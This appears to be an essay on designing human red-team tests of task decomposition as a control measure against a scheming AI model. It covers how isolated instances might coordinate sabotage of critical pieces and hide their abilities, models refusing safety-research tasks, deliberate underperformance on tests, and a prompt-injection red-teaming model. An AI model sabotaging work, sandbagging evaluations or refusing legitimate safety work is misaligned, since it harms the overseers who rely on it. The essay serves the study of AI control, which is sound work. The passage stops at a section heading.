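# How much a human red team should know when it plays a stateless AI in tests of task decomposition

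## How the test works and what the red team may be given

Task decomposition is a proposed safeguard for getting useful work out of an AI model that its developers do not fully trust. The developers split a job into pieces and give each piece to a separate run of the model, which receives nothing else. They worry that the model may be scheming, meaning that it pursues aims they do not want while appearing to cooperate. A scheming model could use its knowledge of the whole job to choose where sabotage would do the most damage. A run that sees only one piece may be unable to tell what the piece is for, and it has no way to coordinate with the other runs.

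One way to find out how well this works is to have people play the model as a red team, a group that takes the adversary's part in a test. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), a review of the practice, traces the term to the US military, which by the 1960s had red teams model the Soviet Union's behaviour against a blue team representing the United States. The review also lists questions for planners of AI red-teaming exercises, among them which threat to test, what instructions to give participants and what access to the model they should have. These questions are awkward to answer in a test of decomposition because the adversary would be many runs of one model that can't communicate with or remember one another, while people communicate and remember without trying. The testers must therefore decide how much knowledge, planning and memory to allow the red team.

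### From one job to many pieces

The safeguard runs in five steps.

1. A trusted process takes in the whole job. It can be a person, ordinary software, or a weaker model that the developers have reason to trust.
2. The process cuts the job up according to a splitting scheme, a general rule such as "one function per piece". The scheme differs from the actual cut that it produces for a given job, and someone may know the scheme without knowing the cut.
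3. For each piece, the process writes an input and starts a fresh instance: one run of the model, with its own input and no access to other runs. Whoever solves a piece is its executor, whether an instance or a person playing one.
4. The executor returns its result and the instance ends. Instances are stateless, which means that they keep nothing from one run to the next. Each starts from its input and the model's fixed weights, the numbers that training has set.
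5. The trusted process collects the results, checks them as far as it can and reassembles them.

Suppose a job has ten pieces with one executor each, and two of the pieces are critical. An executor can make one of four changes to a piece, A, B, C or D. Harm follows only if both critical pieces contain the same change. Changes to the other eight pieces don't affect the outcome, but each gives a reviewer one more thing to notice. An executor who wants to cause the harm therefore has to work out whether their piece is critical, and then choose the same change as the executor of the other critical piece without communicating with them.

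### Why people play the executor

The obvious alternative is to tell a current model to act as the schemer, but it may refuse. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. UK AISI placed four frontier models in the role of coding assistant inside an AI laboratory and looked for sabotage of safety research. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused the safety tasks, citing concerns about the direction of the research, its scope and their involvement in self-training. This is only indirect evidence that a model would refuse to play a schemer, because the tasks they refused were ordinary safety work. Refusal also varies by model. In later tests, the most recent models UK AISI tried almost never refused such tasks.

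A model that agrees to play the executor may still deliberately underperform. UK AISI treats evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises a test and changes its behaviour, as a key problem for evaluations of this sort. If a model underperformed as the executor because it recognised the test, decomposition would look safer than it is. This is a general concern and does not show that any model has deliberately underperformed in a test of decomposition.

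The testers also can't just leave a model to act on its own and count what goes wrong. Souly and colleagues confirmed no instance of research sabotage in their four models, and the later UK AISI tests detected none that arose spontaneously. That is good news about those models, but it leaves the testers with no scheming to measure, so they need someone to scheme deliberately.

Skill is another reason to use people. The model that worries the testers may be more capable than any they can run today, and may recognise a critical piece that a current model misses. People are a rough stand-in for a stronger model, but they can invent a strategy that nobody has written down for them. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), which compares the instructions that human and automated red teams receive, says that people can use judgement to turn context into an attack strategy,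 whereas AI agents need a detailed specification of the attack method. Agents have the advantage that testers can point them at any interface or target model, while people can manage only simple ones. For decomposition the human advantage matters more, because the testers do not know the best strategy. If a prompt spelled out a method, the test would mostly measure how good the prompt's writer was. This reason for using people will weaken as models get better at devising strategies, though the model that worries the testers may well stay ahead of the ones they have.

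### The Relay Game

Experiments with isolated human workers began with a different aim. Research on factored cognition tests whether a complex thinking task can be broken down, level by level, into self-contained sub-tasks that are easier than the original. "Self-contained" is a strong condition, so someone should be able to solve a sub-task of a hard physics problem without having seen the problem or knowing that it concerns physics.

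Ought, a non-profit organisation, studied task decomposition with human participants. In a progress update, Ought (2018) reported that it had so far run only informal experiments with a single user, who did the entire breakdown alone. It planned tests with several users to learn how much harder decomposition becomes with "true isolation". One person who works through every piece remembers the earlier ones, so a single-user test never imposes the isolation that the safeguard depends on.

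The Relay Game, which ran from September to November 2018, spread the work over many people. Ben Goldhaber led it with input from Owain Evans and the Ought team, and Goldhaber and Evans describe it in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*. The problems came from Project Euler, a collection of mathematical puzzles that require both an insight and working code. The first player received only the problem, and wrote notes in a shared document and code in a shared editor. After ten minutes, a second player who had seen none of this work took over the notes and code. The chain continued until someone computed the right answer, which the Project Euler site could verify automatically.

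The 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. They spent a total of 48 hours, an average of 72 minutes per problem, although only 25 of the problems had chains of more than five people. One player working alone would have needed an estimated 20 to 90 minutes for such a problem. Some failures were narrow, and on one problem the players' answer was off by 0.00000001. The longest chain had 41 players and ended with a one-line bug still in the code, which nobody had found in ten minutes.

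Goldhaber and Evans draw few conclusions from these figures. They did not rigorously compare the results with solo work, and they note that players might get better at dividing problems and coordinating with practice. Replying to a reader, Goldhaber said he could not tell whether the difficulty lay in the problems, the teams or the software. One player's recollection is more instructive than the score. The player recalled that some turns began with a ten-page document and no clear next step, and that reading it could use up the whole ten minutes. The player made the most progress when an earlier player had left a small task that didn't require understanding the whole problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

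The Relay Game is thin evidence about sabotage because it had no adversary, and every player wanted the right answer. The isolation was also looser than the safeguard's, since each player inherited everything that earlier players had written. Players used this channel to build conventions, such as the brackets and strikethroughs they began using in early rounds to show later players what to skip. A small number of people also did much of the work across many problems, so a player could be new to a problem but experienced at the game. The low score doesn't imply that isolated saboteurs would fail too, because solving a puzzle requires nearly everything to go right, while the harm in the ten-piece job requires two matching changes.

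A later experiment, reported in Ought's *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), came closer to the safeguard's structure. It split arguments about film reviews into steps. An expert read a whole review, wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, and built a small tree of sub-claims and quotations to support it. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step. Each judge saw one step without the others and estimated how likely it was to be valid. A claim passed only if every step in its tree passed. Across 49 trees, judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. Judges who saw single steps of an argument did better under some scoring settings, but the results varied widely with the settings, which the researchers had chosen after seeing the data. Under one setting, nine trees with false claims passed.

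This experiment did include deliberate falsehoods, but they came from experts who had read everything, and the isolated people were honest judges trying to catch them. In a test of decomposition, the isolated people are the ones under suspicion. Ought also could not keep its participants fully stateless. It had too few to give each person a single step, so many judged several steps of the same tree, and what they remembered of one could influence their judgement of the next. Ought called this "information contamination". It avoided assigning a person to the same tree twice where it could, asked participants whether they had picked up context, and discarded the judgements of those who had.

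### Three affordances and their grades

An affordance is anything the test allows the red team to know, keep or do. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) uses the word in this sense, and gives its red team at least the access and information that real attackers would have, so that any error is on the side of caution. Three affordances are in dispute for a stateless model: knowledge of the split, a pre-agreed strategy, and memory. Each can be granted in degrees, and memory has two rows in the table because it covers two separate permissions.

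| Affordance | Withheld | Partial | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the split | The executor reads one piece and does not know that it is a fragment | The executor knows the splitting scheme but not the actual cut | The executor has seen the whole job and its actual cut |
| Pre-agreed strategy | The executors never meet and share no advice | They settle general rules before they know the job | They plan for this particular job until the pieces go out |
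| Memory within one task | A different person solves each piece | One person solves several pieces, without notes | One person solves several pieces and keeps notes |
| Memory across rounds | New people play every round | The same people return but never learn whether they succeeded | The same people return with notes and past results |

An executor's knowledge can also fall between knowing nothing about the split and knowing the scheme. For example, the executor might know only that developers sometimes split up jobs, which a model might well learn from its training text.

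A pre-agreed strategy is a plan that the executors settle before they receive their pieces and then follow without further communication, even at the full grade. How much they can plan depends partly on whether they have seen the cut. If testers allow full planning but withhold the cut, the executors can still agree on what sort of piece to look for, but they can't make a plan that refers to pieces by number.

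Memory within one task removes the isolation between its pieces. If the same person solves both critical pieces of the ten-piece job and remembers the first while working on the second, that person does not have to match another executor's work without seeing it. A stateless instance never has this advantage when the safeguard runs as designed, so a test that allows it, perhaps because there are too few participants, does not measure that safeguard.

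A red team can remember earlier rounds and still be isolated within each task. A round is one complete pass through the test, from cutting the job into pieces to scoring the result. A person who solves one piece per round, without seeing the others, can still learn over twenty rounds how the trusted process tends to cut jobs and which attempts it catches. Automated red teams often have something similar built in. According to *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, their instructions tend to place scores inside the attack loop, where the scores steer the next attempt, while instructions for human red teams tend to treat evaluation as a separate step after the attack. Replacing people with agents can therefore change how much the red team remembers between rounds, even if nobody decided to change it.

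No published study appears to vary all three affordances with human executors, although one may exist under another name. Arguments about which grades to choose therefore have to rely on related experiments and on reasoning about the model.

### Overestimates and underestimates

A test overestimates the risk when the red team succeeds more often than the real model would, and underestimates it when the team succeeds less often. In the ten-piece job, a round counts as a success if it ends with matching changes in both critical pieces. If the human team succeeded in 30 rounds out of 100 and a real scheming model would succeed in 10, the test would overestimate the risk, and the developers might abandon a workable splitting scheme or pay for checks they do not need. If the figures were reversed, they would deploy a splitting scheme that fails three times as often as they believe.

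The testers cannot measure the model's own rate directly, so they have to argue for the direction of the error. Giving a red team more affordances than the model does not guarantee that the team will do better than the model. More affordances do raise what a given team can achieve, since the team can ignore any that do not help. But unlike people, instances of one model share identical weights. A team that knows how the whole task is divided could still do worse than ten copies that know nothing of the division, if the copies happen to make the same choices and the people do not.

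## The case for giving the red team full knowledge

Since the testers can't measure the real model's success rate, they could look for a rate it is unlikely to exceed instead of trying to imitate it. On this view, they should tell the red team everything about the split, because if a fully informed team fails, a model that knows less should fail too. The idea comes from security engineering, where designers have assumed a well-informed opponent for more than a century.

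### The scheme and the key

August Kerckhoffs published a survey of military cryptography in 1883. His best-known rule, as Petitcolas defines it in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, is that the security of a cipher must lie only in the choice of its keys, and that designers should treat everything else as public knowledge. Designers can still keep the method secret, but they should work as if the enemy already had it.

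In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), Claude Shannon built this assumption into his mathematics, writing that "the enemy knows the system being used". He treated a cipher as a family of ways to encode a message, each with its own probability, and the key as the choice of one of them. In a simple substitution cipher, for example, the method is to swap each letter of the alphabet for another, and the key is one of the 26! (about 4 × 10²⁶) possible tables of swaps. The enemy knows the family and the probabilities, but not the key. A family with only one member provides no secrecy, because the enemy can decode a message as easily as the intended reader.

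A splitting scheme resembles Shannon's family. It allows one or more ways to split a given job, and the key is any random choice the trusted process makes among them. If "one function per piece" allows only one way to split a given program, the scheme has no key, and anyone who has the program can work out the split.

The ten-piece job shows how a key helps. Suppose that the pieces look alike apart from their numbers, and that each executor sees the number of their own piece. If the scheme always makes pieces 3 and 7 critical, an executor who knows the scheme can tell whether their piece is critical, and so whether to attack it. If the trusted process numbers the pieces at random for each job, they know only that their piece has a one in five chance of being critical.

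Suppose also that the executors have agreed beforehand to make change A, that reviewers catch each altered piece with probability 10%, independently of the others, and that a single catch foils the attack. Executors who know which pieces are critical alter only those two and succeed with probability 0.9², or 81%. If the cut is kept secret, so that executors know only the scheme, they do best by altering all ten pieces and succeed with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

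Kerckhoffs's rule therefore supports a test in which the executors know the splitting scheme but not the cut itself. Showing them the cut amounts to giving them the key, which neither Kerckhoffs nor Shannon assumed the enemy would have. A test that does so needs a reason to think the cut is hard to keep secret.

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) explain how to test defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a machine-learning system err. They tell testers to assume that the attacker knows everything about the defence, except that the defender may keep a small secret on two conditions. The defender must be able to replace the secret easily if it leaks, and an attacker must not be able to extract it by querying the system. Fresh randomness at each use qualifies, provided that the attacker knows its distribution. A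 single random vector added to every output does not, because the attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

A cut is easy to replace if the trusted process draws a new one for every job, but one that the developers draw once and reuse every week for a recurring job is closer to the fixed vector. The condition on extraction is harder to meet, because an executor has to receive part of the cut to do any work, and that part may reveal something about the rest. Until someone measures how much the pieces reveal, an advocate of full knowledge can argue that the developers shouldn't count the cut as secret.

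### Attackers with inside help

Nuclear regulation also assumes that attackers know a great deal. Since 1979, US regulations have included a "design basis threat" for nuclear plants. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions About NRC's Design Basis Threat Final Rule*, this is a general description of the potential adversaries that a plant's physical protection must defend against "with high assurance".

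Section 73.1 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Purpose and scope*, defines the attackers that a nuclear plant's owners must defend against. As of July 2026, they are well-trained people who are willing to die and know enough to identify the specific equipment or locations they need. They also have a knowledgeable insider, who may only provide information or may disable alarms and join the attack. The owners can't meet this standard by hoping that attackers won't know which equipment matters. An executor who knows which pieces are critical is in much the same position as these attackers.

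The regulation limits attackers' abilities more than their knowledge. It exempts some spent-fuel stores from planning for a bomb on a boat, and World Nuclear News' *NRC updates terrorism regulations* reported that an update to the rule covered attacks by land, water and the internet but not by air. Carlini and colleagues also limit the attacker's means, since an attacker with no limits could change the model's weights. Testers of decomposition can likewise tell the executors everything about the split and still preserve the isolation they want to test, by keeping the executors from communicating while they work.

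*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, which UK AISI researchers co-wrote, applies similar reasoning to AI. It describes how a hypothetical developer could argue that its safeguards stop novices from using an AI assistant to cause large-scale harm. The red team tries to get the assistant to fulfil a set of harmful requests. Besides at least as much access and information as a novice would have, it has these affordances:

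- Red teamers can submit any input, including a request that they have reworded or broken into parts, and can combine extracts from several answers.
- They learn how correct each submission was and can try again.
- They can take the requests in any order and look for the easiest ones.
- They can use whatever a novice could, including the internet, other AI models, black markets and a cash budget.

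The free choice of order is conservative, meaning that it errs towards overestimating the risk, because real misusers would need the answers in a particular order and in certain proportions. The list as a whole is conservative because the red team can do anything a novice can, so the developer can treat the red team's success as an upper bound on the novices' success. This argument supports giving the red team at least whatever the real adversary will have, but it doesn't establish that the red team should be told everything.

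The safety case also discusses whether to tell red teamers the correct answers they are trying to extract. The most realistic option is to withhold the answers and penalise wrong submissions. A middle option withholds the answers but lets people resubmit every five minutes without penalty. The most conservative option gives them the answers in advance, so that they can see where the assistant is wrong. The hypothetical developer chooses the middle option. However, red teamers in a continuing evaluation will eventually meet requests they have already fulfilled and will know the answers anyway, which favours full disclosure. A test of decomposition has the same difficulty, because someone who has played ten rounds has seen how the trusted process tends to split jobs and can't unlearn it. Giving every player full knowledge at least means the testers know what the players know.

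Carlini and colleagues are blunter about tests at the other extreme, where the attacker doesn't know that a defence exists. They call such tests a bare minimum and see no justification for them. Carlini and a co-author had used one in earlier work to show that some defences failed even against such a weak attacker, and according to the paper, both regret not making this purpose explicit. The equivalent here is an executor who doesn't know that their piece belongs to a larger task. If such executors cause harm anyway, the splitting scheme is seriously flawed, but if they don't, the developers have learnt little about what an executor who knows more would do.

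### Why more knowledge should give an upper bound

The formal argument is short. Let *k* be what an adversary knows, *S*(*k*) the set of strategies that it can follow with that knowledge, and *p*(*s*) the probability that strategy *s* succeeds. The best that the adversary can do is

*V*(*k*) = max *p*(*s*), over all *s* in *S*(*k*).

Now let *k*′ contain everything in *k* and more. Every strategy in *S*(*k*) is also in *S*(*k*′), because the adversary can ignore the extra knowledge. The maximum over a larger set cannot be lower, so *V*(*k*′) ≥ *V*(*k*). An optimal adversary that has seen the whole cut therefore succeeds at least as often as one that has seen a single piece.

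*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) similarly argues that full-knowledge tests measure a defence's robustness most accurately because they allow the strongest attacks. "Accurately" here refers to the worst case, so a test can be accurate in this sense and still give a success rate far from that of a particular model.

The testers observe *h*, the success rate of some actual people, rather than *V*. They want to know *m*, the model's success rate. If the model has no strategies unavailable to people, both *h* and *m* are at most *V*(full knowledge), but either could be larger than the other. To conclude that *m* ≤ *h*, the testers need people whose success rate is close to *V*(full knowledge), or who at least do better than the model would.

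One reason to doubt this is that people are bad at ignoring what they know. *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings* (Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber, 1989) found that better-informed people failed to reproduce the judgements of less-informed ones, even when it was in their interest to do so. Market forces reduced the error by about half. An informed executor might make a similar mistake by assuming that a sabotaged change would be obvious to a reviewer who doesn't know what the piece is for, and so pass up an attack that would have worked. The experiments dealt with economic judgements, so they don't show how large this effect would be in a test of sabotage.

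The derivation also assumes a single adversary, while the executors are separate people. Each of them can ignore the extra knowledge, but that helps only if they all act alike. Suppose two people know they hold the critical pieces of the ten-piece job but haven't agreed on a plan, and each chooses one of the four changes at random. Their changes match 25% of the time and get past the reviewers 81% of the time, so they succeed in about 20% of rounds.

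Now take the case where ten instances know nothing about the split. Each alters its piece, choosing A nine times out of ten and otherwise one of the other three changes at random. The two critical pieces then match about 81% of the time, and all ten changes escape the reviewers about 35% of the time, so the success rate is about 28%. The instances do better than the people although they know less. The nine-in-ten figure is invented, and real instances may not choose so uniformly. If the testers let the two people agree on a letter beforehand, their success rate rises to 81%, well above that of the instances. Testers who want an upper bound should therefore let the red team agree on a strategy beforehand as well as giving it the knowledge.

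Extra material also takes time to read. An executor with ten minutes and a description of all ten pieces may have little time left for their own piece, just as the Relay Game player could spend a whole turn reading a ten-page document. The testers can fix this fairly easily by handing out the material days in advance and starting the clock only when the executors receive their pieces.

Skill is harder to fix than knowledge. The 2025 safety case requires red teamers who are more competent on average than the novices they represent. Its hypothetical developer hires contractors with a record of evading safeguards, pays them a bonus for success, ensures they hold no equity in the company, and drops those who do much worse than the rest. This can work because people more competent than novices are easy to find. A developer can't hire people who are more competent than a model that outperforms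 everyone. If the model can find attacks that people miss, the bound fails however much the people know. UK AISI reported on 23 November 2026 that the choice of attack policy can make an evaluation misleading, and a human team's choice of strategy could mislead in the same way.

Even if an informed red team fails in every round, its true success rate may be above zero, because *h* is an estimate from a limited number of rounds. If the team fails in all 30 of 30 independent rounds, the 95% upper limit on that rate is about 10%.

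### The impossible adversary

The main objection to full knowledge is that it can lead developers to reject a usable safeguard because of an adversary that could never exist. For example, if the trusted process makes a new random split of the task and gives an instance one piece, that instance has not seen how the task was split.

*Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction* (2020) illustrates this dispute. It proposes a watermark, a hidden pattern in a model's behaviour that lets the owner recognise a stolen copy. The paper concedes that an attacker who knows the secret settings can remove the watermark completely, but it calls this "not a realistic threat model", since the attacker should know only that the owner used the method. Kerckhoffs's rule allows that reply in principle, because nobody rejects ciphers even though every cipher fails against an enemy who has the key.

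In the ten-piece job, a red team that has seen the cut and agreed on a letter succeeds 81% of the time, whether the trusted process numbers the pieces at random or makes pieces 3 and 7 critical every time. Yet random numbering reduces the success rate of executors who know only the scheme to 35%. At this grade, the test mainly measures how good the reviewers are, and the developers can't use it to judge whether randomising the cut was worth the effort.

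The 2025 safety case acknowledges that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening AI companies for no reason. It also removes one advantage its red team would otherwise have. A red teamer who finds a trick that defeats the safeguards could use it on every request in the test, while a real novice could use it to get only a few answers before the developer's daily repair. The hypothetical developer therefore also makes a repair whenever a red teamer has obtained answers to a set number of requests.

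Shannon expected the complaint that his assumption was unrealistic, and gave two answers. The first was that an enemy who doesn't know which of three types of cipher is in use can treat the type as the first part of the key and assign a probability to each. An executor can do the same with several possible splitting schemes, so keeping the scheme secret may protect it less than the developers hope. His second answer was that the assumption is "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", because the users of a system must expect the enemy to find it out eventually. That is persuasive about the splitting scheme, because developers will write about how they split jobs and later models may train on what they write.

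This argument is much less persuasive about the cut, because a random choice that the trusted process makes after training cannot be in the model's weights, no matter how long the scheme has been in use. The remaining reasons to show the red team the cut are that the model might infer it from the pieces, and that rejecting a sound scheme might do much less harm than deploying an unsound one.

The second reason depends on how much worse it is to deploy an unsound scheme than to reject a sound one. If it is 50 times as bad, rejecting the scheme does less expected harm whenever the chance that it is unsound exceeds 1 in 51, or about 2%. If it is only twice as bad, the chance has to exceed 1 in 3.

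A similar dispute about cost is now under way in nuclear security. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposes loosening a range of rules, after an executive order told the agency to reduce unnecessary burdens and respond to "credible risks". The agency estimates that the whole package, which also covers drug testing and worker fatigue, would save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, argued in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that the aim was simply to save reactor owners money. It objected especially to dropping the requirement that security forces prevent attacks that would release more radiation than the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

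The comparison with nuclear plants is limited because a trusted process can divide every job differently, while a plant can't rearrange its equipment every day. What an insider reveals about a plant therefore stays useful for years. This makes it harder to justify showing the red team how a job was actually divided than giving a plant's attackers inside help, unless the pieces themselves reveal the division.

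## The case for matching the red team to the model

Advocates of realism argue that a test should estimate what this model could do in this deployment. Developers need that estimate to decide, for example, which splitting scheme to use and how much to spend on reviewers. Giving the red team an affordance that the model lacks makes the estimate less accurate. Advocates of full knowledge accept this error because it is usually an overestimate, which is the safer kind of error. Advocates of realism can answer that an overestimate may still lead developers to make the less safe choice.

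### How an unrealistic affordance distorts a decision

Suppose the developers can afford one improvement to the ten-piece job, in which pieces 3 and 7 are always critical. They could hire better reviewers, who would catch 20% of altered pieces instead of 10%, or have the trusted process number the pieces at random. If the executors have again agreed on change A, the red team's success rates would be:

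| What the executors know | Better reviewers, fixed numbering | Same reviewers, random numbering |
|---|---|---|
| The actual cut | 64% | 81% |
| Only the splitting scheme | 64% | 35% |

Better reviewers look like the stronger design when the red team is told the cut, but random numbering looks stronger when the team is told only the scheme. If the real model would know only the scheme, the supposedly cautious test, which reveals the cut, leads the developers to choose better reviewers, and the model then succeeds nearly twice as often as it would under random numbering.

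The effects of generous assumptions can also multiply. If the model has none of the three affordances and each one doubles the red team's success rate, granting the red team all three turns a true rate of 10% into 80%. The developers can't correct this by dividing by eight afterwards, because they don't know how much each affordance raises the rate.

In *The Perils of Prudence*, Nichols and Zeckhauser made a similar complaint about how government agencies regulate health risks. They wrote that if one set of assumptions implied 1 cancer case per 100,000 people and another implied 1 per 10,000, most agencies would adopt the more alarming set, even if it was far less plausible.

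On the realist view, developers should apply caution when they decide, not when they estimate. If they think deploying an unsound scheme is 50 times as bad as rejecting a sound one, they can weight the two errors that way in the decision. If they also inflate the estimate, they count the same caution twice, and nobody can tell from the result how cautious they have been.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), whose security rules assume well-informed attackers, leans towards realism when it deals with accidents. *Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods in Nuclear Regulatory Activities* (1995) encouraged NRC staff to estimate how likely accidents are, in addition to checking plants against a set list of challenges. According to an NRC summary, the policy aims to make such evaluations "as realistic as practicable" and to reduce unnecessary conservatism. This precedent only partly supports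 matching the red team to the model, because a scheming model would choose where to attack, whereas accidents involve no such choice. The NRC also kept its older practice of layering several defences, so it never relied on the estimates alone.

### GPT-Red's threat model

OpenAI had to settle what an attacker should know and do when it built an automated red team. GPT-Red is a model that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page or an email, in order to take control of the agent. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, set out a threat model, a statement of the attacker's knowledge and powers, which they tailored to a realistic attacker:

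- GPT-Red can change one response that the target model receives from a tool, or a small set of unprivileged files. It can't change how the tool works or edit the file that holds the user's standing instructions.
- It usually sees the user's latest message and the original text of the response or file in question.
- It can try out attacks on the target a limited number of times, without access to the target's weights. After a trial it sometimes sees everything the target did, and often the probabilities that the target gave to each piece of text.

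According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), each training environment has its own threat model, which sets limits on attacks and defines what counts as a successful one. Wallace and colleagues enforce these limits because an agent has many ways to "cheat" by editing things that a real attacker could not reach. Software and AI checks reject any attack that breaks the limits, and GPT-Red earns no reward for a rejected attack.

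The match is inexact in places, since an outside attacker would seldom see the target's probabilities or a full record of its actions. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that one of their evaluations overstates how often real attackers would succeed, because it leaves out protections that surround the model in actual use. Testers of decomposition could likewise state where their tests depart from realism and in which direction each departure skews the results.

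A test can still be demanding when the red team's knowledge is realistically limited. In one trial, OpenAI set GPT-Red against an AI agent that ran a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red had a description of the system and a simulation to practise on, but incomplete knowledge of the underlying model and software. It still achieved all three of its objectives against the live agent.

In another of the paper's experiments, an attacking model tried to make a second model break its instructions. In one condition its attempts were independent, and in the other it saw the result of each attempt and revised the next. For the same number of queries, the attacker that could revise succeeded in more cases, and its advantage was greatest when it had many queries. People who remember earlier rounds may well have the same advantage over a stateless model, in which case a test that lets them remember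 will overestimate the risk. The effect could be much larger or smaller in a test of decomposition, where an executor may get one attempt per round and little feedback.

### Bank tests and the leg-up

European financial regulators have worked out in more detail how to keep a red team realistic without wasting the test. TIBER-EU, short for Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red Teaming, is a framework for staging attacks on the live systems of banks and other financial firms. The European Central Bank (ECB) lists 20 countries on its TIBER-EU page that have adopted the framework. EU law requires significant banks to undergo threat-led tests at least every three years, as the law firm A&O Shearman notes in *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025).

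The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) begins with a threat intelligence provider studying who might attack the bank being tested, why, and by what methods. The provider then writes scenarios that focus on what is "realistic rather than theoretically possible". The bank selects at least three, and the red team has at least 12 weeks to reach a set of agreed targets, called flags. Nobody at the bank, including its defenders, knows about the test except a small control team.

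The framework also allows for handicaps that red teamers have and criminals do not. A criminal group may spend months on preparation and can ignore the law, while the red team has a deadline and legal limits. To compensate, the bank may give the team extra information about its people, processes and systems, provided that an advanced attacker could have obtained it with more time and without regard for the law.

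This suggests that a red team should match the model's ability to coordinate rather than copy its affordances one by one. Human executors do not share weights, so if shared weights help a model's instances make the same choices, banning pre-agreed strategies would leave the people weaker than the model. Letting the people agree on a plan beforehand could then make the test more realistic, even though the instances never plan together.

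A red team may also get stuck halfway because it has run out of time, lacks knowledge of the business, or has met a defence that works. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025) allows the bank to give a stalled team a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network or information about a target system. Leg-ups are meant for cases where no other reasonable option exists, and both the control team and the test manager, who represents the authority, must agree to them. The red team's plan lists the likely leg-ups in advance, with a deadline for each and the person responsible for granting it. In the framework document, the ECB rules out leg-ups that hand over the flags or switch off security controls. The red team must record each leg-up in its final report so that readers can see what the team did alone and what it did with help.

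A test of decomposition could work similarly. The executors would begin with the affordances that the testers think the model has. If they failed in, say, 20 rounds, the testers would reveal the splitting scheme, record the disclosure, and count the later rounds separately. The testers would not be allowed to tell the executors that reviewers would ignore their pieces, because that would disable part of the safeguard.

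Leg-ups are less useful for estimating how often a splitting scheme fails. The people who receive one have already played 20 rounds, so if they do better afterwards, practice may be the reason. This is acceptable in TIBER-EU because its purpose is to show a bank its strengths and weaknesses, and the ECB says that a test does not end in a pass or a fail. Developers who want to estimate the failure rate need separate groups with and without the help.

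### When the testers misjudge the model

Matching requires facts about the model that the testers may not have. If they wrongly assume that an instance can't infer from its piece how the task was divided, their red team will be too weak and the test will underestimate the risk. They can't detect this mistake from the result, because a low success rate looks the same whether the scheme is sound or the red team was badly chosen. A good match can also go out of date. Korbak and colleagues proposed in 2025 that testers should raise a red team's affordances as models become more capable.

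A realist can reply that full access doesn't supply the missing facts either, since it gives an upper bound only if the red team attacks at least as well as the model would. The NRC made a comparable point in its response to comments on its 1995 policy, writing that uncertainty comes from the limits of knowledge and that risk assessment often exposes this uncertainty but does not create it.

The testers can also check what the model can infer, for example by giving instances single pieces from many jobs and seeing how well they guess the rest. If the testers are still unsure, they can assign a probability. Suppose they think there is a one in five chance that the model can infer the cut in the randomly numbered job. It would succeed 81% of the time if it can and 35% if it can't, so their overall estimate is 0.2 × 81% + 0.8 × 35%, or about 44%.

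This reply is weakest when the model might hide its abilities. A scheming model has a reason to guess badly when the testers ask it about the other pieces, and then their estimate of one in five has little evidence behind it. TIBER-EU partly addresses this kind of ignorance by allowing one of a bank's three scenarios to be a "scenario-X", in which the red team uses methods that nobody has yet seen but that experts expect in future. Testers of decomposition could likewise reserve some rounds for an adversary stronger than they believe the model to be. They would need such rounds anyway to calculate the 44%, which depends on the success rates at both levels of knowledge.

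### Testing at several levels

A middle view is that the testers should run the test with different affordances and report how the success rate changes, so that nobody has to decide beforehand which version is right. With two grades for each of the three affordances, this is what statisticians call a factorial design, with 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, or cells. The testers assign people to the cells at random so that the most skilled don't all end up in one of them.

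The table shows what such a test might find for the ten-piece job with random numbering. "Memory" here means memory across rounds.

| Knowledge | Pre-agreed strategy | No memory | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheme only | No | 9% | 26% |
| Scheme only | Yes | 35% | 35% |
| Actual cut | No | 20% | 61% |
| Actual cut | Yes | 81% | 81% |

The "no memory" column follows from the assumptions already in use. The "memory" column is based on the assumptions that people who remember past results learn to match one another's changes 75% of the time (an invented figure) instead of 25%, and that memory adds nothing once they have agreed on a letter.

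The main effect of an affordance is the average success rate in the four cells that grant it minus the average in the four that don't. This effect is about 35 percentage points for knowledge of the cut, 29 for a pre-agreed strategy, and 14 for memory.

An interaction occurs when the effect of one affordance depends on another. Without memory, seeing the cut adds 11 points for executors who have no plan (from 9% to 20%) and 46 points for those who have one (from 35% to 81%), so knowledge and planning strengthen each other. Memory and planning partly replace each other, since memory adds 17 or 41 points when there is no plan and nothing when there is one. Memory's main effect of 14 points therefore matches none of the four comparisons it averages, and testers who reported only main effects would mislead the developers. If instances of the model already tend to make the same changes, forbidding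 the people to remember would make the test little more realistic, and the decision about planning would matter far more.

The table can also show whether the dispute over affordances matters in a given case. Suppose the developers would accept a success rate of up to 40%, a very lax limit that suits these figures. If the true match for the model is in the "scheme only" rows, they can go ahead without settling whether it can plan or remember, because all four cells are below 40%. If the model might infer the cut, they have to find out more, because three of the four cells in the lower rows are above 40%. If all eight cells had been below 40%, advocates of realism and of full knowledge would have agreed on the decision.

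### What 240 rounds can show

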